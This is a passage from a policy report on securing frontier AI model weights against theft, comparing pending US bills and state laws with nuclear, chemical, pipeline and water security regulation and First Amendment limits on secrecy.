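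The next Congress may be more receptive. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control it, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes AI as one of the party's concerns. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for legislation in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). But Trump could veto a bill, and his administration has preferred voluntary agreements. Of the three bills, only SAFE AI has sponsors from both parties, and its only Republican sponsor is Celeste Maloy of Utah.

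### What state law already requires

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company prevents insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring its unreleased weights without permission. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's 2026 act also require developers to describe how they secure weights, but none of the three laws specifies how strong the protection must be.

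The description still has some legal force, because in California a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But this also gives developers a reason to promise less, so that they have less to violate. The amounts are also small for the largest developers. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, puts the state penalty caps at between $1 million and $3 million.

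State incident reporting is even weaker against espionage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury or a loss of property. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model without causing such harm, the developer might therefore have no duty to report it under those laws. The July FRONTIER text closes this gap by counting any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as an incident.

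### Whether federal law would displace the states

Several federal plans would have at least partly overridden these state laws. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, proposed a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Guarding weights is part of development, so the ban would probably have suspended the state rules on weights.

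The same draft would have replaced them with similar federal duties and much larger penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day. For weight security alone, that might have been a good trade. LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed the draft as written but said that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The July FRONTIER text limited preemption to three functions and left states free to regulate deployment, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, however, none of the three bills under consideration would override stronger state laws, and the sponsors of SAFE AI call theirs a floor (Office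 of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Developers will therefore probably keep their state duties into 2027. The worst outcome for weight security would be a law that overrode the states but required only model testing, because it would remove even the duty to describe protections.

### The best arguments against a new law

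An annual audit is a minor expense for a company that spends $1 billion on AI development. Contractor-style duties could be a greater burden, because they could slow down engineers and keep foreign researchers away from the company's best models. Supporters can reply that other people would bear much of the harm from a theft. That justifies some spending but doesn't establish how much, and imposing the full set of duties would make private investors pay for a public benefit. Congress could share the expense by offering loans or grants for secure data centers.

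**Entrenchment.** Large companies can absorb compliance costs that would put a new competitor out of business, and some have asked for regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing of powerful models in 2023. FRONTIER's supporters answer that the bill applies only to developers with very large AI budgets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that this leaves smaller companies free of "unnecessary federal red tape." This is a good answer for startups but a weaker one for a company that has just grown past the threshold. Once the law was fully in force, such a company would have only 90 days to comply, which is enough time to write a plan but not to build a secure data center.

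Large companies may also try to weaken the rules. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The bill would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results (terms summarized in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Anthropic calls these sensible policies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

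A duty to guard a model's weights makes no sense once the developer has published them. The July FRONTIER text therefore protects only nonpublic weights, so a company that planned to publish a model would have to secure it until release. Critics of open models will see a loophole, since a developer could end its security duties by publishing the model, which would also make it available to the foreign services the law was meant to keep out. But forbidding publication would be a much bigger step than requiring developers to secure their weights. If Congress wants to forbid it, the bill should say so explicitly and not leave Commerce to find that power in a cybersecurity clause.

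**Speed of change.** Most of SAFE AI's measures would start 18 months after enactment, by which time developers will have replaced their current models several times. Agencies can take even longer to settle the details. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. Supporters can point to the July FRONTIER text, which would have Commerce review its rules at least once a year. Congress could also write a few simple duties, such as logging every copy of the weights, into the statute itself and have them start immediately.

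### What a bill would need

To put a developer with no classified contract under duties like a cleared contractor's, Congress would have to enact at least these clauses:

- *Coverage from the start of training.* The July FRONTIER text defines a frontier developer as one that has begun training a large enough model. MONITOR's approval requirement applies at release. SAFE AI's tests come before internal use, when the weights already exist.
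- *A duty to protect weights to a government standard.* FRONTIER has the duty but, in its revised form, no binding federal safety standards. SAFE AI has government standards, but the reported ones concern how models behave. The reported terms of MONITOR include no such duty. Under the November framework, the government would set the safeguards and examiners would test whether they prevented theft, but the hazard levels themselves do not cover theft.
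- *Vetting of people who can copy the weights, with a right to contest a refusal.* This is missing from FRONTIER's list of required topics, from the reported terms of MONITOR and SAFE AI, and from the framework. The security playbook proposed in the Intelligence Authorization Act covers vetting, but only as advice.
- *Limits on foreign ownership and influence.* The same four proposals lack these too.
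- *An insider-threat program and reports of suspicious contacts.* FRONTIER would treat a break-in as an incident, but not a foreign agent's approach to an engineer. Neither duty appears in the reported terms of MONITOR and SAFE AI or in the framework.
- *Government inspection of the premises.* The framework provides for it. SAFE AI would put officials inside the company, though to test models. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers.
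- *Penalties for poor security before a theft occurs.* SAFE AI's civil penalties could serve this purpose if the bill also contained a security duty. Blocking a release, which all three bills allow, would not punish a developer for leaving an unreleased model exposed.
- *A way out for older models.* Commerce could release some of them by raising FRONTIER's computing threshold. The reported terms of MONITOR and SAFE AI include no end date, and neither does the framework.

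## Nuclear plant licensing as a precedent for security duties on private firms

Congress has already imposed most of the security duties of cleared contractors on one private industry, nuclear power. As a condition of its operating license, the owner of an American nuclear plant must keep armed guards on site, vet workers, defend the plant's computers and admit federal inspectors, even if it has no government contract and holds no classified information.

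### How the license creates the duties

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids a company to run a reactor or possess special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) without a license. Under the Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues these licenses and can make rules and orders to protect public health and the "common defense and security," a phrase broad enough to cover theft and sabotage. The Act also bars most foreign-controlled companies from owning reactors, although Congress relaxed that limit in 2024 for investors from many friendly countries.

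The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's security rules are in 10 CFR Part 73. A reactor owner writes plans for physical security, guard training, emergencies and cyber security, and the Commission must approve them. The owner must have the required protection in place before fuel arrives. A comparable AI law would require a developer to secure its data center before training begins.

If inspectors find a violation, the Commission can issue a notice, impose a fine, or modify, suspend or revoke the license. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* adds that the Commission can order a plant to shut down. Without a license, the owner cannot sell power from the plant.

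### The attacker a plant must defeat

Part 73 starts from a "design basis threat," a description of the attacker that a plant must be able to defeat. The public version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, describes trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, have help from an insider, and may strike from several directions. It also covers truck bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks, but does not specify the number of attackers.

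Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, a plant must have at least ten armed responders on site at all times, with no other duties that could interfere with their response. Filling ten posts around the clock takes at least 42 full-time guards, before allowing for leave and training. Vital equipment must be behind at least two barriers, and the plant must staff two separate alarm stations continuously. Guards must search everyone who enters the protected area, except police on official duty and armed officers returning to their posts.

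Congress has empowered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to authorize a plant's security force to carry machine guns, even where state law would forbid them.

The cyber security rule, section 73.54, protects the digital systems that a plant uses for safety, security and emergency response. It is meant mainly to stop hackers from disrupting those systems. Data theft that disrupts nothing would be a secondary concern at a reactor but the main concern at an AI developer.

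### Vetting the staff

Under section 73.56, the plant owner decides who may enter sensitive areas without an escort. The NRC's *Access Authorization* lists checks of a worker's military, criminal, credit and education history, interviews with references, drug and alcohol tests, and psychological screening. Supervisors then watch for changes in behavior. The owner must also consult industry databases and turn away anyone another plant currently bars.

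The criminal check uses FBI fingerprint records, which an ordinary employer generally cannot search without legal authority. Congress provided that authority for nuclear plants in the Atomic Energy Act, and an AI law could likewise let developers check people who handle model weights.

This vetting is intrusive, but it is not a security clearance. Foreign nationals can pass it, and the rules' guidance covers how to confirm their immigration status. Section 73.56 is therefore more workable than the NISPOM's citizenship rule for a developer with many foreign researchers. However, the Commission designed its rules to find unreliable or dangerous workers, and a patient foreign agent with good credit and a clean record might pass.

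### Mock attacks and their results

Since 2005, Congress has required the Commission to test each plant's defenses at least every three years with a simulated attack, called a force-on-force exercise. Inspectors study the site and design a scenario with help from US Special Operations Command. A mock attacking force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor. Electronic gear simulates the gunfire, and a second shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

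*The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) recounts that the NRC had tested security at 57 plants by 1998, and that 27 failed to stop mock attackers from simulating a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. In 2025, the NRC rated 30 of 33 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. The figures are not directly comparable because the threat, the guards and the scoring have all changed since 1998, but the early failures are good evidence that an approved security plan can fail when tested.

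In 2025 the Commission also carried out 162 security inspections, including some with mock attacks, at power plants and fuel facilities. The inspections produced 64 findings, two of which led to tougher enforcement. Of the 61 findings at power plants, 41 came from cyber security inspections, although those plants have long experience with regulation. A new regulator of AI developers should expect cyber security to take up even more of its time.

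The consequences of failing an exercise can be mild. Every ineffective exercise from 2018 through 2025 led to a "green" finding, the lowest of four levels, which requires no further regulatory action once the owner corrects the problem.

### More protection for more dangerous material

The Commission sorts special nuclear material into three categories, so a laboratory with a few grams of plutonium does not need a large armed guard force. "Highly enriched" in the table means at least 20 percent of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Uranium-233 is a rarer bomb material.

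| Category | Amount at the site | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | At least 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 2 kg of plutonium or uranium-233 | Armed force able to defeat theft as well as sabotage; mock attacks |
| II | Smaller amounts, but more than 1 kg of that uranium-235 or 500 g of plutonium or uranium-233; also 10 kg or more of uranium-235 at 10–20 percent enrichment | Controlled area, intrusion alarms, screening of people with unescorted access |
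| III | Smaller amounts, but more than 15 g of any of these; also larger amounts of less enriched uranium | Controlled area, monitoring for intruders, a planned response |

Category I fuel facilities are, in one respect, a closer match for AI developers than reactors are. Reactor owners mainly have to prevent sabotage, while these facilities must also prevent theft of nuclear material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses only two, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee.

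A graded system would suit AI too, but its thresholds would need updating more often. Computing thresholds go out of date as training methods improve, whereas two kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous today as they were in 1979, when the Commission wrote the Category II rules. The nuclear rules still developed a gap, because after the September 11 attacks the Commission ordered extra protection at fuel facilities with Category I and III material but wrote no measures specific to Category II, which only small non-power reactors then held. It now wants to update the Category II rules, as companies plan reactors that use more highly enriched fuel.

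### Protecting security plans without classifying them

The government protects most details that would help a thief at a nuclear plant, such as guard schedules, as Safeguards Information rather than classifying them. Congress created this category in section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, and it includes security plans and the location of certain vital equipment. Only people who have had a background check and have a need to know may read the information. The company must lock up the documents and keep digital copies on computers isolated from any network.

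These rules bind anyone who produces, receives or acquires the information, "whether or not a licensee," so they cover guard companies and software suppliers as well as the plant owner. Unlike a patent secrecy order, they also specify how the information must be stored. An AI law could protect a developer's security plans in the same way and apply similar storage rules to model weights, without requiring a clearance for everyone involved.

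Some license holders do need classified information, and 10 CFR Part 95 requires them to get a facility clearance and follow rules based on the NISPOM. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, the NRC acknowledges that cleared companies now face duplicate and inconsistent requirements under the two sets of rules, and proposes limiting Part 95 to requirements unique to its licensees.

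Congress could adopt the same division for AI. All frontier developers would have ordinary security duties under a license, and only employees who needed classified warnings about foreign spies would need clearances. That would be less disruptive than the Energy Department's access permits for Restricted Data, which require a clearance for everyone who handles the protected material.

### Raising the duties after September 2001

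After the September 11 attacks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used its power over existing licenses to raise security requirements by order, without first conducting a full rulemaking. An order in January 2003 tightened staff vetting. Two more orders that April covered guard training and a stronger design basis threat. According to the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), the Commission had approved every plant's revised security plans by October 29, 2004. It did not write similar requirements into its general rules until March 2009.

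The nuclear plants kept running while their owners made the changes, whereas the Commerce Department's June export letter to Anthropic took effect immediately. A licensing agency can give companies time to comply and still punish those that fail to.

### Attacks beyond a private firm's means

Days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, two campaigners asked the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to have the Pentagon place anti-aircraft weapons at nuclear plants. The Commission never required defenses against attack from the air. When it revised the design basis threat by rule in 2007, it reasoned that a private security force should have to defeat only threats it could reasonably be expected to handle, and that the federal government was responsible for stopping hostile aircraft.

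The advocacy group Public Citizen and others sued, arguing that the Commission had left out an obvious threat. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule. The challengers had a fair point, because an attack does not become less likely just because a private company cannot stop it. But making the company responsible for stopping hijacked jets would not have given it a way to do so. Even Lyman, a strong critic of the Commission, writes that there are no practical protective measures against them.

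The limit on private duties predates the 2001 attacks. Under another Commission rule, 10 CFR 50.13, reactor owners need not protect against attacks and destructive acts by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The NRC likewise describes the design basis threat as focused on "non-state actors," and cites this focus as one reason to loosen the storage rules for Safeguards Information.

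This is the most serious weakness in the nuclear precedent for AI, because officials worry most about foreign intelligence services. Section 50.13 concerns destructive attacks, so it would not literally excuse a company that let a spy copy its files. Still, nuclear law gives little support for making a private company defeat a determined state on its own. Congress would have to decide which state-backed attacks a developer must be able to stop, such as bribing an engineer or stealing a password, and what help the government would provide against the rest.

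### The retreat of 2026

The rules are getting weaker. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in reactor security. The Commission's staff proposed cutting security inspection hours by about half (King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*), but wanted the Commission to run two mock attacks at each plant every three years. The commissioners went further and decided that, once the current cycle ends in 2028, the Commission will only observe an exercise that the plant's owner conducts (Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*).

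Lyman calls this legally dubious, and the statute supports that criticism. It provides that "the Commission shall conduct security evaluations" that include such exercises, and it requires the Commission to reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the results. The Commission could answer that observing an exercise is part of conducting an evaluation. Its staff also cite more than 25 years of experience, and no more than two exercises a year have been ineffective since 2018. But that record comes from tests the Commission ran, so it does not show how rigorously owners would test themselves.

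The June 2026 proposal would also drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let some plants rely on the police. It would save the industry an estimated $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Including the Commission's own savings, the total is $45 million to $52 million a year, or about half a million dollars for each of the 95 operating reactors counted in Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The per-reactor figure is rough because the proposal also changes drug testing and the rules for other nuclear sites. The minimum was apparently still in force in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major reactor change the Commission had finalized under Trump's order.

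The Energy Policy Act of 2005 set how often nuclear plants' security must be tested but left open to dispute who should play the attacker and who should judge the result. If Congress wants independent tests of AI developers' security, it should specify both.

### How well the analogy holds

A reactor stays where it was built, and nuclear material can be counted. If two kilograms of plutonium go missing, an inventory will eventually show the loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a developer would have to depend on access logs and limits on how much data can leave its network. Armed guards would also do less good, since a hacker can steal weights without coming near the building.

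Nuclear licensing also has a different history. When Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954, after eight years of government monopoly, it required a license from the start, so investors knew the terms before they built anything. Frontier AI developers already sell services that a sudden license requirement could interrupt. The 2003 orders weaken this objection somewhat, because they imposed heavy new duties on plants that had run for decades. But those plants already held licenses, while Congress would first have to create a license for AI, with a transition period for existing models.

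Supporters can reply that the duties would affect very few companies. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover no more than 15 companies, and the NRC already oversees security at 95 reactors. A small regulator could know each developer well and adjust its requirements to each one, as the NRC does with its two Category I fuel facilities.

The work would be greater than the number of companies suggests, though, because each developer's weights may be stored in dozens of data centers. Guarding 30 such sites to the reactor standard would take more than 1,200 guards. Congress would do better to attach the duties to the weights wherever they are, so that a cloud company storing a developer's weights would have to guard its copy too. Part 73 similarly requires license holders to protect nuclear material in transit as well as at the plant.

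## Chemical and pipeline security rules as precedents for duties graded by risk

Congress can impose security duties on private companies without requiring a license. Starting in 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) covered sites that held at least a set amount of a dangerous chemical, whether or not their owners did any work for the government. Most sites only had to fill in a form, while the dangerous ones had to vet staff, follow an approved security plan and admit inspectors. This model would be easier than nuclear licensing to apply to frontier developers, since they already operate without a license. But Congress let CFATS expire in July 2023.

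### How a chemical plant entered the program

The program began with a section of a 2006 spending law that required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set security standards for high-risk chemical sites. DHS published its rule the following April. The text, eCFR's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), remained in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, although officials cannot enforce it.

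A list of more than 300 chemicals determined who had to report. The reporting threshold for a chemical could depend on how an attacker might use it. For chlorine, CISA, the DHS agency that ran the program, gives a threshold of 2,500 pounds for the risk of toxic release and 500 pounds for the risk of theft.

Suppose a company in Ohio that makes pool cleaner started storing 3,000 pounds of concentrated chlorine in portable cylinders, which put it over both thresholds. While the program was running, the company would have gone through these steps:

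1. Within 60 days, it filled in an online form called a Top-Screen, and a person chosen by a corporate officer vouched for the answers.
2. DHS decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, could give it a provisional place in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. DHS could presume that a company was high-risk if it ignored the form.
3. Within 90 days of hearing from DHS, the company assessed its own weak points, including threats from insiders. DHS then settled the tier.
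4. Within 120 days of a further notice, the company submitted a site security plan.
5. DHS reviewed the plan, inspected the site, and either approved the plan or explained what was wrong with it.
6. The company carried out the plan and audited itself every year. It filed a new Top-Screen after about two years if it was in Tier 1 or 2, and after about three if it was in Tier 3 or 4.

The plan had to meet 18 performance standards, which were stricter for higher tiers. They covered areas including fences, theft, insider sabotage, hacking, background checks, training and incident reports. CISA's *Risk-Based Performance Standards Guidance* (2009) explained how officials judged compliance. DHS could reject a plan for failing to meet a standard, but not just because it lacked a particular measure. The pool-cleaner company could therefore protect its cylinders with a locked cage, cameras or a guard,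 as long as the result met the standards for its tier.

Inspectors usually gave 24 hours' notice. If they found a violation, DHS could order the company to fix it. DHS could fine the company up to $41,093 a day or shut it down only if it disobeyed the order. The company could contest the order before an official who had not taken part in the investigation, and the order was normally suspended in the meantime. A year of fines at the maximum rate comes to about $15 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford, so the power to stop operations would matter much more than the fines.

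GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that by 2023 the agency had found about 3,200 (7 percent) of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities to be high-risk. The screening form therefore spared most companies the expensive duties.

DHS took much longer to approve the plans than to write the rule. Claims Journal (2014) reported that a congressional committee had found about 3,111 sites still without an approved plan seven years after the program began. DHS also had doubts about its list of 4,011 higher-risk sites, because coding errors had led it to treat some densely populated areas as lower threats. A regulator supervising 15 AI developers would have far fewer plans to review, but could make the same kind of mistake in assigning tiers.

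### Checking staff against the terrorist watchlist

The personnel standard required companies to check the identity, criminal history and right to work of staff with access to restricted areas or critical assets, and to look for terrorist ties. The same checks applied, where appropriate, to unescorted visitors with such access. Companies could do most of these checks themselves, but they could not search the government's terrorist watchlist. CISA began searching it for them in December 2015, starting with the most dangerous sites, and extended the service to all covered sites in July 2019, 12 years after the rule.

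A company could send workers' names to CISA, rely on another DHS vetting program, electronically check workers' federal transportation credentials, or look at badges from a program that vets people for terrorist ties. The last option was the weakest because a guard might not be able to tell that a badge was fake or revoked.

By DHS's count, the program vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the watchlist. It cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. That is cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack, though being on the watchlist does not prove that any of them was. The checks may also have deterred others from applying, but nobody has measured this effect.

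The terrorist watchlist would do little to protect model weights, since an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be on it. But an AI law could use the same arrangement, with the developer submitting names and the government searching its own counterintelligence records. Congress would have to authorize and fund that service, because a company can do little to vet for foreign spies without access to the relevant records.

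### Why the program lapsed

Congress never made the program permanent. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend it for two years, but an attempt to take up the bill in the Senate failed on July 26, and the authority expired on July 28. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) quotes Senator Rand Paul, who argued that the program burdened business, kept new companies out of the industry and duplicated other agencies' work.

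Paul had some evidence for the last point. In 2021, GAO compared eight federal chemical security programs with the CFATS standards and found that six contained some duplicative requirements. But this finding better supported merging programs than letting one expire with no replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* features a spokesperson for an industry group that wanted to keep the standards, even though its members had to pay for them.

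CISA immediately canceled upcoming inspections and moved its roughly 100 inspectors to a voluntary program. According to CISA's *Industry Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Resources*, the agency can no longer require companies to report their chemicals or carry out their security plans, including plans it had already approved.

*Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023) reports that CISA had been inspecting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them. At that pace, it would have carried out about 6,400 more inspections by December 2026. Murray also estimated that in the first four months after the program lapsed, companies had to decide whether to grant access to 36,000 people without a watchlist check. At the program's past rate, about one of them would have been a match.

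Murray ran the program and wanted it restored, and CISA has never formally assessed how the lapse affected security. But the companies and trade associations GAO interviewed also named the loss of vetting as their biggest security problem since 2023.

Congress had still not restored the program when GAO reported in September 2026. CISA also had far fewer people to provide voluntary support, as the staff actively supporting chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. GAO recommended a voluntary vetting service, but DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. A chemical company that wants to check its workers against the watchlist therefore cannot do so through CISA.

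An expiration date in an AI law would force Congress to revisit rules that may become outdated quickly. But it would also let a few senators end a program by delaying a vote, even when nearly the whole House supports it. Congress could instead require a review every few years and keep approved security plans in force until it votes to change them.

### Pipeline directives within weeks of an attack

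The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Before 2021 it offered pipeline companies voluntary cybersecurity guidelines and did not track which companies followed them. In May 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline caused a week-long shutdown of 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline serving the East Coast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

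TSA issued its first mandatory directive that month and a second in July. Operators of critical pipelines had to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, look for weaknesses and take specified technical steps.

TSA could act this quickly because 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2), which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, lets it issue a security directive without public notice or comment when transportation security requires immediate action. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic took effect just as fast, but without any interagency review. Congress could give an AI regulator the same emergency power as TSA, with the same 90-day limit.

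In 2022 TSA began telling pipeline companies what security outcomes they had to achieve. For example, a company had to separate its office computers from its pipeline controls well enough that the pipeline could keep running safely if hackers got into the office network. The company chose the method and wrote a plan for TSA to approve. A director at the industrial security firm Dragos, quoted in SecurityWeek, said this approach could accommodate differences between companies' systems.

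TSA has had more trouble making the duties permanent. On November 6, 2024, it announced *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (TSA, 2024), a proposed rule covering about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators, 115 of which run pipelines. The pipeline and higher-risk rail operators would need a TSA-approved cybersecurity program, with a yearly evaluation and independent assessors, and would have to report incidents within 24 hours. TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years. That averages about $730,000 a year per operator, though bus companies would pay much less because they would mainly have to report incidents.

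The rule was still not final in June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service thinks President Trump's order to cut regulation could delay or narrow it. Meanwhile, TSA has kept its emergency directives in force. It extended them in January 2025 (PolicyRisk, *TSA Extends Pipeline Security Rules for Another Year*, 2025), and a year later critical pipelines still had to submit plans for approval (PolicyRisk, *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*, 2026). More than five years after the attack, TSA was still relying on temporary orders instead of a permanent rule, which the public would have had a chance to comment on.

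### The water rule that EPA withdrew

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to impose cybersecurity duties on water systems without a new law or rule. States already inspected public water systems through periodic checks called sanitary surveys, under regulations based on the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974. In a March 3, 2023 memorandum, EPA announced that those regulations also required states to examine the cybersecurity of the equipment that runs these systems.

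Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court on April 17, and two water associations joined the case, according to Mitchell Williams. The states argued that the memorandum amounted to a new rule, which EPA had issued without the required public notice, as JD Supra explains. The court put the memorandum on hold on July 12, and EPA rescinded it in October because of the litigation (Fox 2023, *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*).

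The water associations also objected that sanitary surveys would be an ineffective way to check cybersecurity, as well as burdensome for states and utilities (NACWA, *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo*, 2023). The American Water Works Association, one of the groups that sued, still called for strong cybersecurity measures after it won, but said the surveys were "not the right tool for the job" (AWWA, 2023).

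The court never decided whether the 1974 law could support cybersecurity duties. EPA might have answered the complaint about public notice with an ordinary rulemaking, but it was still in a weaker position than TSA, whose statute expressly covers security and emergency directives. An agency that tried to regulate AI developers' security under an old law about something else would be closer to EPA's position, and would also face the major questions doctrine. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges also no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

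### What tiers for AI models could look like

An AI law based on the chemical program would list dangerous capabilities instead of chemicals and set thresholds by test results instead of pounds. The tiers below are illustrative and not taken from any bill. Each tier would also include the duties of the less dangerous tiers.

| Tier | What the model can do | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Large model with no dangerous capability found | Screening form, a log of every copy of the weights, incident reports |
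| 3 | Gives skilled attackers useful help in a listed field, such as hacking | Approved security plan; background checks on people who can copy the weights |
| 2 | Matches experts in one listed field | Government vetting of those people; yearly inspections |
| 1 | Matches experts in several listed fields, or can do most AI research by itself | Mock attacks, unannounced inspections, government help against foreign intelligence services |

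The two thresholds for chlorine suggest that AI models should face a stricter test for theft than for sale. A thief could run a model without the developer's safeguards, so officials should base its security tier on what it can do without them.

Congress could protect weights before a model can be tested by borrowing from the chemical rule, which covered sites that *planned* to hold a listed chemical. A developer would file its form before training starts, and the regulator could assign a provisional tier based on the planned computing power and the abilities of the developer's previous model. If the developer refused to file or to allow tests, the regulator could presume the model belonged in Tier 1.

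Chemical sites left the program when they reduced their stocks. The regulator could lower an AI model's tier once anyone can download an equally capable model, even though the original does not become less capable with age.

The chemical timetable would be much too slow for AI. Companies had up to 270 days to make their three submissions, not counting DHS's review time, and developers can release a better model in less time than that. The regulator could impose the most urgent duties sooner by emergency directive.

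For the rest, a law could require outcomes, such as that no single employee can remove the weights from the network. A detailed list of required equipment would soon be out of date, because developers change their systems constantly. But compliance with outcome standards is harder to inspect, because it is much easier to tell whether a locked cage protects chlorine than whether a developer's custom software protects its weights. The regulator would need to hire people who could judge such software, or accredit outside assessors and check their work.

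## Free speech limits on secrecy for privately created information

The First Amendment may limit Congress's power to forbid a frontier developer from publishing its model weights, or to forbid its researchers from explaining how they trained the model. Requiring the developer to encrypt the weights, log every copy and isolate its servers does not stop anyone from speaking. Cleared contractors have agreed in writing to both the security measures and the limits on disclosure.

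The government could try to impose three kinds of duties on a developer that has signed no agreement with it: safekeeping requirements, bans on releasing weights, and bans on publishing research. The government's risk of losing in court rises in that order.

A safekeeping rule, such as a ban on keeping model weights on an unencrypted server, has as little to do with expression as a fire code does when it applies to a newspaper's printing plant. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York officials close an adult bookstore that customers used for prostitution, because the law they enforced had nothing to do with books.

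A safekeeping rule can become a ban on speech, however, if the government decides who may see the material. The July text of the FRONTIER Act avoids this by letting the company publish its weights. If a statute let a developer show its weights only to people with a government-approved need to know, it would in practice forbid publishing them.

### Prior restraint

Courts are more hostile to prior restraints, which ban speech before publication, than to punishment afterward, partly because the public cannot judge whether a ban was justified without seeing what the government suppressed.

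The leading early case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state court had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper that accused local officials of tolerating gangsters. The Supreme Court reversed that order 5–4, but said that in wartime the government might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of soldiers.

Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused 6–3. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher treat this as the general test for a ban on publication, although only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion.

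Newspapers could publish the Pentagon Papers even though these were leaked government documents. A developer that wants to publish research it paid for itself starts with a stronger free speech claim than the newspapers had.

### The hydrogen bomb article

A court has only once directly considered a ban on publishing secrets that a private person worked out independently. In February 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Zhang and Henderson recount that Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and collected public information.

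The magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. They offered to help rewrite that material, and the government sued on March 8 after the magazine refused. The government accepted that some of the facts were public but argued that it was dangerous to explain together several concepts that nobody had ever disclosed in combination. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the article described the essential design of the weapon. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the information and that the country was not at war.

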